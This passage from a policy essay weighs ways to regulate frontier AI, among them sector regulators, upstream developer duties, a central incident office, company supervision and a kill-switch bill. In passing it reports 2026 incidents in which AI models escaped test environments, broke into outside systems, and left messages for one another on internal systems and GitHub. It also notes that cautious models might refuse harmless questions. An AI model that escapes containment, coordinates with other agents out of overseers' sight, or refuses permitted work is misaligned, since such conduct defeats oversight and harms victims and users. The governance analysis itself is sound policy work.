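Most of the cost is staff. Every agency would need people who understand AI, and the weakest agencies would probably wait longest to get them. Each agency would also have to write its own rules, which could take years. The plan does little about a model that breaks out of a test, because no agency's field covers what happens inside an AI laboratory.

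#### Model duties upstream, sector rules downstream

A second approach makes the developer responsible for what training puts into a model, and the hospital or bank responsible for how it uses the model. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this, as does the staged approval that Stein and Dunlop proposed in *Safe before sale*. This approach closes the coverage gap between the developer and the sector regulator, and it is best suited to the risks of weapons and hacking.

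Such a system needs a central office staffed by people with rare skills. The Next Web reported in July that the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources didn't match its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

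California has the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while the government verifies what they say, and concludes that the state needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports. Regulators and companies are recruiting from the same small group. Three contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

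Overlap is the other drawback, as the EU's dispute over machinery showed. A company that trains a model and also sells a medical product built on it would answer to both the central office and the medical regulator. The overlap would be smaller if the central office tested only for severe harms and left accuracy in each field to the sector regulator.

More testing also creates risks, as the July incidents showed. Anthropic's models got out through an outside company's test environment, and the British institute is also an evaluator. A law that requires dangerous tests should set security rules for whoever runs them, including the government.

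Regulators at the two levels also have to share what they learn. An AI office that found a model giving bad advice in emergencies could refer the problem to the health regulator, which would then have to act or explain publicly why it would not, as under American chemicals law.

#### One office for incident reports

A single office that received incident reports from every developer could close the aggregation gap that Schwab and colleagues found in all twenty jurisdictions, without taking over any regulator's powers. Such an office would have had a good chance of connecting the 2026 cases. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on an internal system in May, and agents in the British tests did the same on GitHub in July. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only because OpenAI had published an account.

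This is probably the cheapest of the proposals. The Commission already has a reporting form for serious incidents, which states that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The office would still need enough staff to read near-miss reports, and a rule for passing them on. The AI laws in the EU and the three states currently require developers to report to public authorities, but don't require a developer that discovers a break-in to tell the victim. The victims in Anthropic's case learned of their break-ins because the company chose to contact them.

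Reports also depend on someone recognising an incident. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in May, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it, even within the company.

#### Supervising the company

A regulator could instead supervise frontier developers as companies, much as a bank supervisor does, and leave sector regulators to oversee how the models are used. This would cover laboratory tests, security and internal use, which rules on released models tend to miss, but it would do little for patients. Faegre Drinker reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive has called for an oversight body. Supervising companies this way would require a new institution, which would compete for the same few experts and might grow too close to the handful of companies it supervises.

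After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill. According to The Next Web, their AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer of any model that cost at least $100 million to train to keep the technical ability to slow it or shut it down. This is a sensible minimum, but OpenAI was able to stop its tests once it noticed the problem, and it needed to notice sooner.

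### Whether every user should pay for a few dangerous uses

Most users of frontier models use them to write letters, summarise documents or fix software. Opponents of upstream duties object that these users would pay for testing of bioweapons and hacking risks unrelated to their own use. These users would also wait longer for new models, and a cautious developer might make its model refuse harmless questions about biology or computer security. Opponents argue that regulating dangerous uses instead would not affect other users.

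The objection is strong against broad duties. If a developer had to show before release that its model was accurate in medicine, law, lending and every other field, the work would have no clear end, and people who wanted the model for writing fiction would have to wait for its medical tests. Sector regulators can handle accuracy in the fields where it matters.

Sector-by-sector regulation is much weaker against a short list of severe harms. Nobody can regulate how a criminal uses a model if the criminal never applies for permission, and a hospital can't remove an ability that its model gained in training. The developer can test for that ability once on behalf of all its customers, and only a few companies would have to do this testing.

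Developers can also give different users different levels of access. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets trusted security teams use its models' hacking abilities for defence. A biologist at a known laboratory could get similar treatment, so a safeguard on the public version needn't restrict everyone equally. But someone has to verify users' identities, and a small laboratory or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify.

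Some of the delay that critics attribute to upstream rules would happen without them, but after an accident instead of before one. After July, OpenAI postponed training runs and accepted controls that slowed its research, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests while it investigated. Neither company was acting on a regulator's order.
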